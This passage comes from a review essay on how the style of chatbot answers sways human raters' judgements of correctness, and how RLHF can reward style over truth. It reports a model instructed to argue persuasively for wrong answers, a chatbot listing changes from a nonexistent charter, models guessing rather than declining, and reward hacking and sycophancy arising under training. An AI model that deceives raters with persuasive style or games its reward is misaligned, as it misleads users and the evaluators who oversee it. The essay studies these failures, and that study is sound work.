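In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues asked one group of workers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 answers, and another group to score the same answers from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. They estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less. Inconsistency here means misreporting information in the request, such as an article the model had to summarise.

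People can only penalise the errors they notice, and a false date is harder to notice than a refusal, so this result doesn't mean that they care little about truth. The workers who marked errors also agreed least about factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and most about refusals (0.94), so their marks for factual errors were less reliable.

The same experiment happened to include a good test of the halo effect. To catch inattentive workers, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed an answer that the model had written for a different request. Such an answer is irrelevant but no more likely to be false, and the instructions were to judge factual correctness regardless of the request. Workers rightly marked these answers as less relevant, but they also marked them as having more factual errors and internal contradictions. They apparently decided that the answer was bad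 and then found other things wrong with it.

### A friendly chatbot with half its facts wrong

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, came close to the crossed design that could show whether style hides errors from raters or outweighs them. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress from Champawat, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito.

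Participants were randomly assigned a warm or a neutral chatbot. The warm answers were the neutral ones rewritten with emojis, emotional words, "Amazing question!" at the start and an offer to discuss the topic further at the end. The facts were therefore the same in both styles, unlike in the experiment with cautious and assertive answers.

When the chatbot was wrong, the warm tone roughly doubled the odds that people chose its answer. Yazan and colleagues treat this as their most important result on tone. But warmth had almost the same effect when the chatbot was right, raising the odds of agreement by a factor of about 1.9, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth seems to have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, without making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. It also didn't significantly reduce the accuracy of their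 final answers.

The greeting and offer also made the warm answers wordier. Still, this is better evidence about $\beta$ than comparing ratings of different answers, because only the style changed.

Everyone in the study could also search the web, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Eighty-two people visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 visited none. The number of such pages people visited did not predict whether they answered correctly. One possible reason, which Yazan and colleagues favour, is that people saw the chatbot's answer first and accepted the first page that seemed to agree with it. Web pages also disagree on these questions, so a search could easily turn up support for the wrong answer.

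People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate. But the same person did no better on questions where they used these tools more, so the difference may come from the kind of person who uses them. The study had no group without search, so we can't tell whether being able to check helped at all.

### When the rater doesn't know

A rater who doesn't know the facts can judge an answer only by its text. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the text reveals about whether an answer is correct. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 hard two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and got 49% right, no better than guessing. They then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer whether or not it was true.

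In the final discussion, the model always argued against the student's answer to a question the student had been unsure about. It persuaded the student 76% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 82% of the time when it argued for a wrong one. The difference isn't statistically significant, so there is no sign that students could tell sound arguments from unsound ones. Their accuracy on these questions was 51% before the discussion and 47% after it.

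This is close to the worst case for a rater. The same skilled writer produced both the true and the false arguments and was told to make them as persuasive as possible, so the writing offered little help in telling them apart. An ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to defend its mistakes. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that true arguments had an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answer.

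AI answers can also replace what people know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. The questions covered small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and the researchers chose a model that got almost all of them wrong. When participants weren't paid for accuracy, those without the model got 27.5% of the questions right, while those with access to it got 9.2% right. Some people with access must have given false answers to questions they would have answered correctly without it.

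People with the model were also more confident. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average without payment was 76 out of 100 with the model and 30 without it. In the first two experiments, people left questions blank or answered "I don't know" 36% and 44% of the time when they had no AI, but 6% and 3% of the time when they could ask for its advice.

Marcoccia and colleagues compared wrong advice with no advice. They didn't vary how confidently the model wrote, so their results can't separate the effect of its style from the effect of having an answer at all. The results are still relevant to rating forms, because raters always see the model's answer before judging it. If seeing an answer affects raters in the same way, they may leave a "can't tell" box empty even when most of them can't tell.

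### Experts and their disagreements

Experts should judge facts better than crowd raters because they know more of them. Wu and Aji's English graduates penalised major errors more heavily than their crowd raters did, and Hosking and colleagues themselves found nearly five times as many factual errors as their crowd raters in answers with no special instruction. But neither group specialised in the subjects of the answers, and they may have done better because they took more time. If so, a company could get much of the benefit by paying ordinary raters to work slowly.

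Feeling knowledgeable about a topic may even make people worse at spotting errors. In the study of warm and neutral chatbots, people who said they were more familiar with a question's topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answer.

Specialists who judge answers in their own field often disagree, as EuroExec's business experts did. For *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (Hish, Nagendran and Compton, 2026), ten psychiatrists rated answers to 38 questions about the antidepressant escitalopram. Half of the answers came from ChatGPT and half from MIND, a small model that Hish and colleagues had built to draw only on patient leaflets and similar material. The psychiatrists knew that AI had written all the answers, but not which model had written each one. They said whether they agreed that each answer was accurate, complete and safe,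 and which of the two they preferred.

Their agreement, measured by Kendall's $W$, was 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is even lower than it looks. When $m$ raters rank answers at random, $W$ averages $1/m$, which is 0.10 for ten raters. The average correlation between two raters' rankings is

$$\bar r = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1},$$

or about 0.01 here, if Hish and colleagues calculated $W$ in the usual way. They describe the agreement as slight but statistically significant. Part of the explanation may be that the psychiatrists gave most answers the top mark, which left little variation for them to agree on. Even so, one psychiatrist's opinion of a particular answer was almost no guide to another's.

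The averages for the two models are more informative, because they combine hundreds of judgements.

| | ChatGPT | MIND |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (words) | 45 | 84 |
| Rated accurate | 78.9% | 71.6% |
| Rated complete | 56.3% | 70.3% |
| Rated safe | 83.4% | 83.9% |
| Preferred | 57.6% | 42.4% |

The psychiatrists rated ChatGPT's short answers as more accurate but less complete. This suggests that as a group they judged the two qualities separately, since an overall preference for one model would have put it ahead on both. The short answers may also have scored higher on accuracy because they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Hish and colleagues suggest that a trade-off between accuracy and completeness may be unavoidable.

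But the accuracy ratings were the psychiatrists' opinions, and nobody checked the answers claim by claim. An automated grader that Hish and colleagues also used scored MIND higher than ChatGPT on every quality, including accuracy, so either the psychiatrists or the grader must have been wrong about which model was more accurate. The four early-career psychiatrists also preferred ChatGPT more strongly, choosing it 72% of the time, while the other six were almost evenly split.

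### Long forms and long answers

If raters rely on style when they are short of time or energy, dense answers and long forms should make them rely on it more. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect over three rounds of ratings in *Plausibility as Failure*. Three evaluators judged answers from four chatbots without knowing which chatbot had written each one. They scored many separate criteria on the first form, answered plainer questions on the second, and on the third marked only whether the answer contained certain kinds of error.

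The evaluators kept confusing the criteria, for example mixing up correctness with depth in the first round and with being up to date in the second. Scores sometimes contradicted the comments beside them. One evaluator complained that an answer was "too brief" to be fully justified, although Oliveira and colleagues considered it clear and complete. More references tended to raise an answer's credibility, even when they were irrelevant or didn't work.

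In the last round, the questions contained traps, such as one about the changes made by a UNESCO charter on AI education that doesn't exist. Gemini replied that there was no such charter, then listed changes anyway. None of the evaluators objected, even on a form designed for reporting errors.

Oliveira and colleagues conclude that evaluators relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser. The study can't show that fatigue was the cause, because the questions and forms changed every round and the number of questions fell from ten to seven to six. All three evaluators also belonged to the research team. The study's detailed examples are still useful because the evaluators were academics who knew the study was about errors, yet they missed some.

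### Rating procedures that researchers have tested

Some of the best evidence supports telling raters that an answer may be wrong. *Fakes of Varying Shades* used a genuine, a slightly false and a badly false version of each answer. When the question was what colour the sun is when viewed from space, the three answers were white, pale violet and neon green. Half of the participants saw a warning that the answers might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts. The warning made readers doubt only the fabricated answers.

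| Version | Accuracy rating (1–5), no warning | With warning | Falsehood detected, no warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
| Slightly false | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25.3% | 31.8% |
| Badly false | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48.4% | 57.4% |

With the warning, the truth gap between genuine and slightly false answers grew from 0.69 to 0.87 points, and the gap between genuine and badly false ones grew from 1.42 to 1.70. The warning raised $\alpha$, but people still missed more than two-thirds of the subtler falsehoods. It had no significant effect on which answers people "liked", so a company that collects likes or votes may gain less from a warning than one that asks for accuracy scores. The false versions also differed in style. Some contained phrases such as "closely guarded secret", and raters may have used these as clues that a chatbot's own mistakes don't usually contain.

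Paying for accuracy helps too. Marcoccia and colleagues offered some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. In three experiments, this raised the share of correct answers among people with access to the misleading model from 7–11% to 14–17%. It also made people consult the model less often when they had the choice. But they still did much worse than people without AI, who got 27–33% right, though larger payments might help more.

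Feedback had a larger effect on whom people trusted. Jones and colleagues report that people who saw the correct answer after each discussion later followed a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned which assistant to believe. A company could give its raters similar feedback by mixing in answers it has already checked. That is an extrapolation, because these participants were learning whether to trust a single assistant, while a rater has to judge answers one at a time.

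Asking raters to check for errors before they give an overall score has weaker support. Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from people who had just marked an answer's errors and from people who hadn't. The first group's scores correlated more strongly with almost every kind of error. But a halo effect could explain this, as it may for EuroExec's experts, because that group supplied both the scores and the error marks. A better test would compare both groups' scores with errors that someone else had found. Wu and Aji tried a similar remedy, separate scales for accuracy and language, but it didn't significantly improve their crowd's judgements.

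The crowd missed many errors despite instructions to use Google or Wikipedia, which suggests that telling raters to look things up isn't enough. Giving them the relevant source might work better, since it would save them the search and show them the passage that matters, but the studies described here did not try it. They also did not compare ratings of the same answers with and without the model's name. Hiding the name is a sensible way to stop a brand's reputation from affecting the scores, but the writing itself can still influence raters. Oliveira's evaluators didn't know which chatbot they were judging, and they still mistook length and references for quality.

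Other recommendations haven't been tested by the people who made them. Hosking and colleagues suggest using a trained, well-motivated group of raters or carefully combining several raters' judgements. Combining judgements would cancel out raters' individual quirks, but if most raters find an assertive answer more believable, the average will have the same bias. *Fakes of Varying Shades* calls for extensive training of anyone who evaluates fabricated content. In their review of chatbots' stock phrases, Wu and colleagues propose separately measuring repeated wording, its suitability and its effect on people's beliefs.

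## How the relation differs between small and frontier models

When answers from different models are pooled, good style can seem to predict correctness even if it doesn't for any single model. Suppose a small model writes well in 40 of its 100 answers and is right half the time, regardless of style. A frontier model writes well in 90 of its 100 answers and is right 90% of the time, also regardless of style. These invented figures give the following counts.

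| | Well written, correct | Well written, wrong | Badly written, correct | Badly written, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Frontier model | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Both | 101 | 29 | 39 | 31 |

Of the 130 well-written answers in the combined collection, 78% are correct, compared with 56% of the other 70. The correlation between good writing and correctness is 0.23 across the collection but exactly zero within each model.

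Style here is a clue to which model wrote the answer. A well-written answer has a 69% chance of coming from the frontier model, and a badly written one has a 14% chance. This helps visitors to an anonymous arena, who don't know which models are answering. But most people know which chatbot they are using, so the writing gives them no further information about whether the answer is correct.

The general rule splits the covariance of style $s$ and correctness $c$ into two parts:

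$$\mathrm{Cov}(s,c) = \mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(s,c \mid m)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}(\bar s_m, \bar c_m).$$

The first part is the average covariance within models, and the second is the covariance between the models' averages. In the example, the first is 0 and the second is 0.05, so the whole relation comes from the difference between the two models. Adding much weaker or much stronger models to a sample usually makes the second part larger. The sample's correlation then overstates how well style predicts the correctness of a single answer from a known model.

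This problem affects real data too, including EuroExec, whose correlations across all gradings mix six models of different ability. When Zilinskas and colleagues controlled for which model had written each answer, the association between bold text and winning French votes fell by more than half. Mixing models can also have the opposite effect. If the better model is wordier, as GPT-5.5 was in EuroExec, concision looks less favourable in a mixed sample than it is within each model.

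### Small models that copied ChatGPT's manner

The small model in the example writes badly more often than the frontier model, but a small model can learn to write like a large one. In 2023, many developers were training small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that the resulting models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training imitators with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, 71 crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

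The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style, but their factual knowledge had not improved. The last row below gives the 13-billion-parameter model's scores on Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions about subjects on Wikipedia.

| | Before imitation | After imitation | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph where ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
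| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Score on Natural Questions | 20 | 15 | 31 |

In the first two rows, ChatGPT's figures are below 100% because they compare two of its answers to the same prompt. The imitation models came very close to those figures. But on factual questions they scored half as well as ChatGPT, and worse than they had before they were trained to imitate it.

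ChatGPT and a model trained to imitate it both answered a question about how one machine-learning method, called actor-critic, improves on an older one. Both answers opened with an overview, listed the differences and closed with a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, while Gudibande and colleagues judged the imitator's to be completely inaccurate. A crowd rater who didn't already know the subject would have had no reason to prefer either.

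The workers' choices were preference votes, so they don't isolate style, and they came from different questions than the factual scores did. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the expected wording, so a model that has learned to answer conversationally may lose points for phrasing. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the drop to tension between chat-style training and this kind of test. It is therefore safer to conclude that the imitation models gained no factual knowledge than that they lost a quarter of it.

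Gudibande and colleagues also compared two ways of improving a model. Adding more imitation data moved the style closer to ChatGPT's, but the crowd's ratings soon levelled off and accuracy stayed flat or fell. Starting from a larger model raised both ratings and accuracy. The correlation between ratings and accuracy across models therefore depends on why the models differ. It would be positive among models of different sizes, but could be zero or negative among models of one size trained on different amounts of imitation data. A buyer comparing small models may be closer to the second case, because many small models now learn from a larger model's answers. This last point is an inference, and the models tested are long obsolete.

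A model could learn facts by copying answers that contain them. Training the same 13-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers raised its score from 20 to 27. A few thousand examples can teach a narrow set of facts, but covering everything people ask about takes far more. A small model can learn a writing style with much less training because the style is the same for every subject.

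### Specific advice on short stories

In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) collected separate human scores for the specificity and correctness of feedback from eight models, most of them in pairs of different sizes. The feedback was on very short stories, many of which the researchers had damaged by deleting a sentence, swapping two sentences, or translating the text into German and back ten times. Three people judged each of 1,920 pieces of feedback. Among other things, they said whether a suggestion was specific to the story and whether following it would improve the story.

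The study calls the answer to the second question "correctness". This answer is a rater's opinion about a story, not a checked fact, but the rater can form it by reading a few sentences, without outside knowledge. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Specificity | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomz 7B | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Bloomz 176B | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.90 | 0.76 |
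| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Across all eight models, the correlation between the two scores is 0.98. Without the two Bloomz models, which are older and much weaker, it is 0.60, which could be chance with only six models.

This doesn't mean that specificity matters less in better models. A correlation shrinks when one of the two quantities hardly varies, even if the underlying relation is unchanged. If the spread of one score falls to a share $u$ of what it was, and nothing else changes, a correlation of $r$ becomes

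$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}.$$

Leaving out the Bloomz models reduces the spread of the specificity scores to about 13% of its original size. The formula then predicts a correlation of about 0.55, close to the actual 0.60. So the same relation may hold among the better models, but their specificity scores are too similar for it to help much in choosing between them.

The same people gave both scores, so a halo effect may have raised all of these figures. Rashkin and colleagues also prompted all eight models with and without two examples of feedback. When given the examples, the models often repeated them instead of commenting on the story. Average specificity fell from 0.85 to 0.80 and average correctness from 0.72 to 0.67. The same models wrote both sets of feedback, so differences in ability between models can't explain why the scores fell together. The averages don't show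 whether this happened in the strong models as well as the weak ones.

In the table, a model's generation mattered more than its size. Bloomz 176B has nearly 20 times as many parameters as Gemma 2 9B but scored less than half as high for correctness. In each of the four pairs, the larger or newer model scored higher, by 0.02 to 0.07, but these differences are far smaller than the gap between Bloomz and the other models.

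### Error rates within one family

Comparing models that one company released at about the same time removes much of the difference between generations. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) did this for three model families in *HalluHard*, using the citation test described earlier. These are the error rates without web search, averaged over the test's four subjects.

| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
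|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.1% (nano) | 75.9% (mini) | 71.8% (standard) |
| Claude 4.5 | 79.5% (Haiku) | 65.6% (Sonnet) | 60.0% (Opus) |
| Gemini 3 | 69.5% (Flash) | – | 61.9% (Pro) |

The larger model made fewer errors in every family. The companies don't publish parameter counts, so "larger" here means the model at the top of the range.

The rates are so high partly because the questions are hard and partly because of how Fan and colleagues count errors. The model had to cite a source for each factual claim, and an automated judge looked up that source, so a true statement with the wrong reference counted as an error. A programming answer failed if it used any package or function that doesn't exist. The judge agreed with human annotators on about 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim.

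Model size helped much more with some subjects than with others. From Haiku to Opus, the error rate fell from 62.5% to 25.7% in programming, but only from 95.7% to 85.6% in medicine. Web search cut Opus's average error rate from 60.0% to 30.2%, a bigger drop than from Haiku to Opus. Fan and colleagues didn't test the small models with search, so we can't tell whether it would have closed the gap between them and Opus.

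They didn't collect style ratings either. What their figures establish is that the chance of an error differs a lot between models, and this changes what a given style rating means. In odds form, the earlier formula for the chance that a well-written answer is correct becomes

$$\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{well written})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{well written})} = \frac{a}{b} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

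Suppose a small model and a frontier model both write 95% of their correct answers well ($a$) and 70% of their wrong answers well ($b$), but the small model is right 50% of the time and the frontier model is right 90% of the time ($\pi$).

| | Chance of being correct if well written | Chance of being correct if badly written |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 58% | 14% |
| Frontier model | 92% | 60% |

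On these invented figures, a badly written answer from the frontier model is slightly more likely to be correct than a well-written one from the small model, so knowing which model wrote an answer predicts correctness better than knowing how well it is written. Style changes the odds of correctness by the same factor for both models, but a well-written answer from the frontier model is only 2 percentage points more likely to be correct than that model's average answer, compared with 8 points for the small model.

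### More citations from the same model

Fan and colleagues measured something close to precision of wording within single models. They gave two frontier models the legal questions at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers, and counted the distinct sources the models cited.

| Model and effort | Distinct sources | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
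| GPT-5.2, none | 647 | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 798 | 28.8% |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 882 | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 920 | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, low | 734 | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, medium | 895 | 44.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 1,073 | 44.8% |

Turning on reasoning sharply reduced GPT-5.2's errors and also increased its citations. With further increases in reasoning effort, the link between citations and accuracy mostly disappears. Claude Opus 4.5 cited 46% more sources at high effort than at low effort, so its answers would have looked better researched, but their claims were about as likely to fail the check.

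These comparisons are between settings, so they don't show whether answers with more sources were more reliable at a given setting. But unlike the mixed samples, they hold the model constant. The Colombian study's results are broadly similar, as its automated relevancy scores were at best weakly related to correctness within each model.

### Ordinary questions from patients

On easier questions, small models may be nearly as accurate as large ones. In *REPQA*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 533 common health questions, such as how to quit smoking or why high blood pressure is dangerous even without symptoms. They asked for simple language without medical terms. To measure accuracy, they had GPT-4o-mini take a multiple-choice quiz using each answer as its source, and counted how often it chose the right option.

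With the four question types weighted equally, the 12 proprietary models averaged 79.6% and the ten smallest open models 78.0%. The proprietary group includes cheap models such as GPT-4o-mini, so this isn't a clean comparison of frontier and small models. Still, the gap is far smaller than the differences on HalluHard, and larger models within a family didn't reliably do better. Qwen 2.5 scored about 76% at both 7 billion and 72 billion parameters.

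The quiz may be part of the reason. It tests whether GPT-4o-mini can find the right information in an answer, so false statements elsewhere in the answer don't lower the score unless they bear on the quiz question. GPT-4o-mini could also sometimes answer from its own knowledge, although Qiu and colleagues revised the questions to make this harder. Either problem would shrink the differences between models.

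Qiu and colleagues collected no human ratings of style. They measured readability with the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which gives harder text a higher American school grade. The grade's correlation with accuracy was about 0.3 across the proprietary models and 0.2 across the ten small open ones. Harder text was slightly more accurate in both groups, but with so few models, a correlation would have to be around 0.6 to stand out from chance. The study shows no sign that the relation depends on model size, but it can't properly test this.

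The 32-billion-parameter Qwen had the lowest accuracy of all 25 models, about 70%, and wrote some of the simplest text, at a grade level of 3.7 when Qiu and colleagues had asked for 6. Its text may have left out information needed to answer the quiz. Training models to write more readably often reduced accuracy too, a drop that Qiu and colleagues attribute to oversimplification.

### When every model writes well

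Frontier models differ less from one another in style than a mix of old and new models does, which makes style ratings harder to use in two ways. The correlation in the story-feedback scores shrinks, and raters' disagreements don't shrink along with the differences they are judging.

If raters' errors are spread as widely as the real differences in style, half of the variation in the ratings is real, and the ratings' correlation with anything else can be at most 0.71. If the spread of the real differences then halves while the errors stay the same, only a fifth of the variation is real, and the maximum correlation drops to 0.45. EuroExec's experts graded only frontier models, and they agreed so little that a similar effect may have influenced their ratings, but nobody has tested this by having the same experts grade small models too.

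Where frontier models do differ in presentation, the better-presented work isn't always more accurate. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared work by seven models with work by human experts on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks involved documents such as spreadsheets, slides and reports, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and the professionals judged 47.6% of its work as good as the human's or better.

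Opus 4.1 had the best overall result. According to the graders' written reasons, it stood out for formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and Opus 4.1 most often because it hadn't followed the instructions. If the sample had also included much weaker models, both would probably have scored high on both qualities, and the difference between them would have been hard to see.

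The evidence for that contrast has limits. OpenAI, which makes GPT-5, ran the study. "Accuracy" included following instructions as well as getting calculations right. The graders' reasons cover only what they noticed, so a false figure they missed would not count against a model. Graders may also have recognised some models by stylistic features, such as the em dashes in OpenAI's output.

A further experiment suggests that better presentation can raise ratings without any change in a model's knowledge. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work, look at its layouts as images and avoid excess words. The stray black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. The instructions also asked for correct content, so better presentation may not account for the whole gain.

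Frontier models still differ a good deal in the substance of their work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to identify the key findings.

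Those are faults of judgement, and a clearly written report could contain all of them. This is an inference, because the grades cover the whole work and don't separate style from facts. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* gives a similar impression, based on hands-on use, that Fable 5.2's remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. If so, raters would also find them harder to spot.

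### How often frontier models guess

Simple factual errors haven't gone away, however, and some frontier models make far more of them than others. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis, lets models decline to answer. In the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is second only to Claude Fable 5.2 for the share of questions answered correctly. But on the questions it didn't get right, Astra at its maximum effort gave a wrong answer 59% of the time instead of declining to answer. In October, the firm had put this rate at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, though not all at the same effort setting.

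If a model answers a share $A$ of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on a share $g$ of the rest, the chance that an answer it does give is correct is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{answered}) = \frac{A}{A + g(1-A)}.$$

Two models could each be able to answer 60% of the questions correctly (an invented figure) but differ in how often they guess on the rest. If the first guesses wrongly on 59% of the remaining questions, 72% of the answers it gives are correct. If the second does so on only 4%, the figure is 97%, so a definite answer from it is far better evidence.

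The same should apply to precise wording. An exact date is probably right if the model giving it seldom guesses, but a model that usually guesses may give one only because someone asked for it. This is an inference from the measured guessing rates, since the test scores answers, not how specifically a model writes.

OpenAI advertises GPT-6.2 Astra's writing as "more direct and specific", with less filler, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). These qualities roughly correspond to concision and precise wording. A reader who takes them as signs of accuracy could be misled, because the model guesses more often than not when it lacks the answer.

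That doesn't make Astra inaccurate in general. IBTimes UK also reports OpenAI's result on a legal test where models work from several documents and score zero on the main measure if they make a material factual error, such as inventing a citation. Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. A model may guess freely when it answers from memory and still be careful when it works from documents. So even for one frontier model, how far to trust a specific detail probably depends on whether it came from memory or from a document.

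Frontier models differ so much in how they guess that knowing a model is a frontier model is a poor guide to whether its precise wording indicates correctness. To find out whether size also matters, researchers would have to measure the correlation between style ratings and correctness within each model, then compare small models with frontier ones. AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis (2026) added to its index in September, may provide some of the data. It grades models on long office projects for verifiable task success, analytical quality and presentation quality. Researchers could test the question directly by correlating task success with presentation quality across one model's tasks, then doing the same for a smaller model.

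## What happens when models are trained on these ratings

Developers also use ratings to train models, and a link between style and correctness may weaken or reverse once a model has learned to score well. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) similarly defines reward hacking as cases where a measure correlates with the real goal in a system's ordinary behaviour, but training on the measure breaks the correlation and leaves the system doing worse on the goal than before. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found reward hacking in simulated tasks such as traffic control, even where the measure and the goal were still highly correlated after training.

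### How ratings become a reward

People can't rate every answer a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict human ratings. It usually learns from preference votes. It gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores until the Bradley–Terry formula gives high probabilities to the choices people made.

The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the chatbot moves from its original behavior. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Style can influence it at two stages, because raters may reward good writing and the reward model may exaggerate that preference.

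### One part correctness, four parts style

Suppose that an answer's rating is the sum of its correctness and its style,

$$r = c + s.$$

Style and correctness both have a mean of zero, so a positive value means better than average. They are independent, with standard deviations of 2 for style and 1 for correctness, so the variance of the rating is 4 + 1 = 5.

The slope of the best straight line for predicting correctness from the rating is

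$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(c, r)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(c) + \mathrm{Cov}(c,s)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)} = \frac{1 + 0}{5} = \frac{1}{5}.$$

The same calculation for style gives 4/5. So an answer rated 5 points above average is, on average, 1 point more correct and 4 points better written. Style gets four times as much of the gain because its standard deviation is twice that of correctness, which makes its variance four times as large.

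If correctness and style both follow bell curves, the top tenth of answers by rating average 0.78 for correctness and 3.14 for style. The top tenth by correctness alone would average 1.75 for correctness, more than twice as high.

The other result is that, among answers with the same rating, each extra point of style means one point less of correctness, because the first equation can be rearranged to $c = r - s$. For example, an answer rated 3 might have a style of 1 and a correctness of 2, or a style of 3 and a correctness of 0. In the top tenth, where ratings still vary a little, the correlation between style and correctness is −0.63, compared with zero among all the answers.

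Training changes how likely a model is to write each answer, which is slightly different from picking the best answers out of a pile. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger $\beta$ means stronger pressure to score well. When the pressure is weak, the average of any trait $g$ changes by about

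$$\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, r).$$

The covariance with the rating is 1 for correctness and 4 for style, so the gains again split one to four. If style and correctness are normally distributed, this ratio is exact however strongly the model is optimized for the rating. Training then shifts only the two averages, so the correlation between style and correctness across the trained model's answers stays at zero. The negative correlation appears when someone keeps only the best-rated answers or compares answers with equal ratings, but it need not appear across everything a trained model writes.

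### Which assumptions matter

In this example, training on ratings still makes answers more correct, but inefficiently. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) points out that if independent noise of this kind were the only problem, true quality would always rise with the reward. True quality did not always rise in its experiments, so at least one of the assumptions must have been wrong.

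Independence matters most. If style and correctness have a covariance of $k$, the slope for correctness becomes

$$\frac{1 + k}{5 + 2k}.$$

If the correlation between correctness and style is 0.3, $k$ is 0.6 and the split improves to about one part correctness to three parts style. At −0.5, selecting for high ratings has no effect on correctness, and at any more negative correlation it makes answers less correct. Selection can reduce correctness only because style varies more than correctness. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves that when the goal and the error in the measure (here, style) both follow bell curves, selection always improves the goal if the goal varies more than the error.

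The outcome also depends on the shape of the distributions. With bell curves, the correlation between rating and correctness falls from 0.45 among all answers to 0.20 in the top 10% and 0.15 in the top 1%. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the correlation eventually reaches zero, but extremely slowly. The result can be worse if the error has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a model can then earn an arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than before training. The reward models they measured seemed to have light tails, so this may be more of a risk for future systems.

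The effect also depends on how often the model was already right. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, the change in a yes-or-no trait, such as being correct, is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is how often the model has the trait before training. With the same difference in reward between right and wrong answers, accuracy changes about 25 times as much on a question the model gets right half the time as on one it gets right 99% of the time. A biased reward should therefore do the most damage on questions where the model is unsure.

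The claim about equally rated answers depends only on the rating being a sum of the two qualities, which don't have to be independent or follow bell curves. Random disagreement among raters would weaken the trade-off.

### Longer answers and higher rewards

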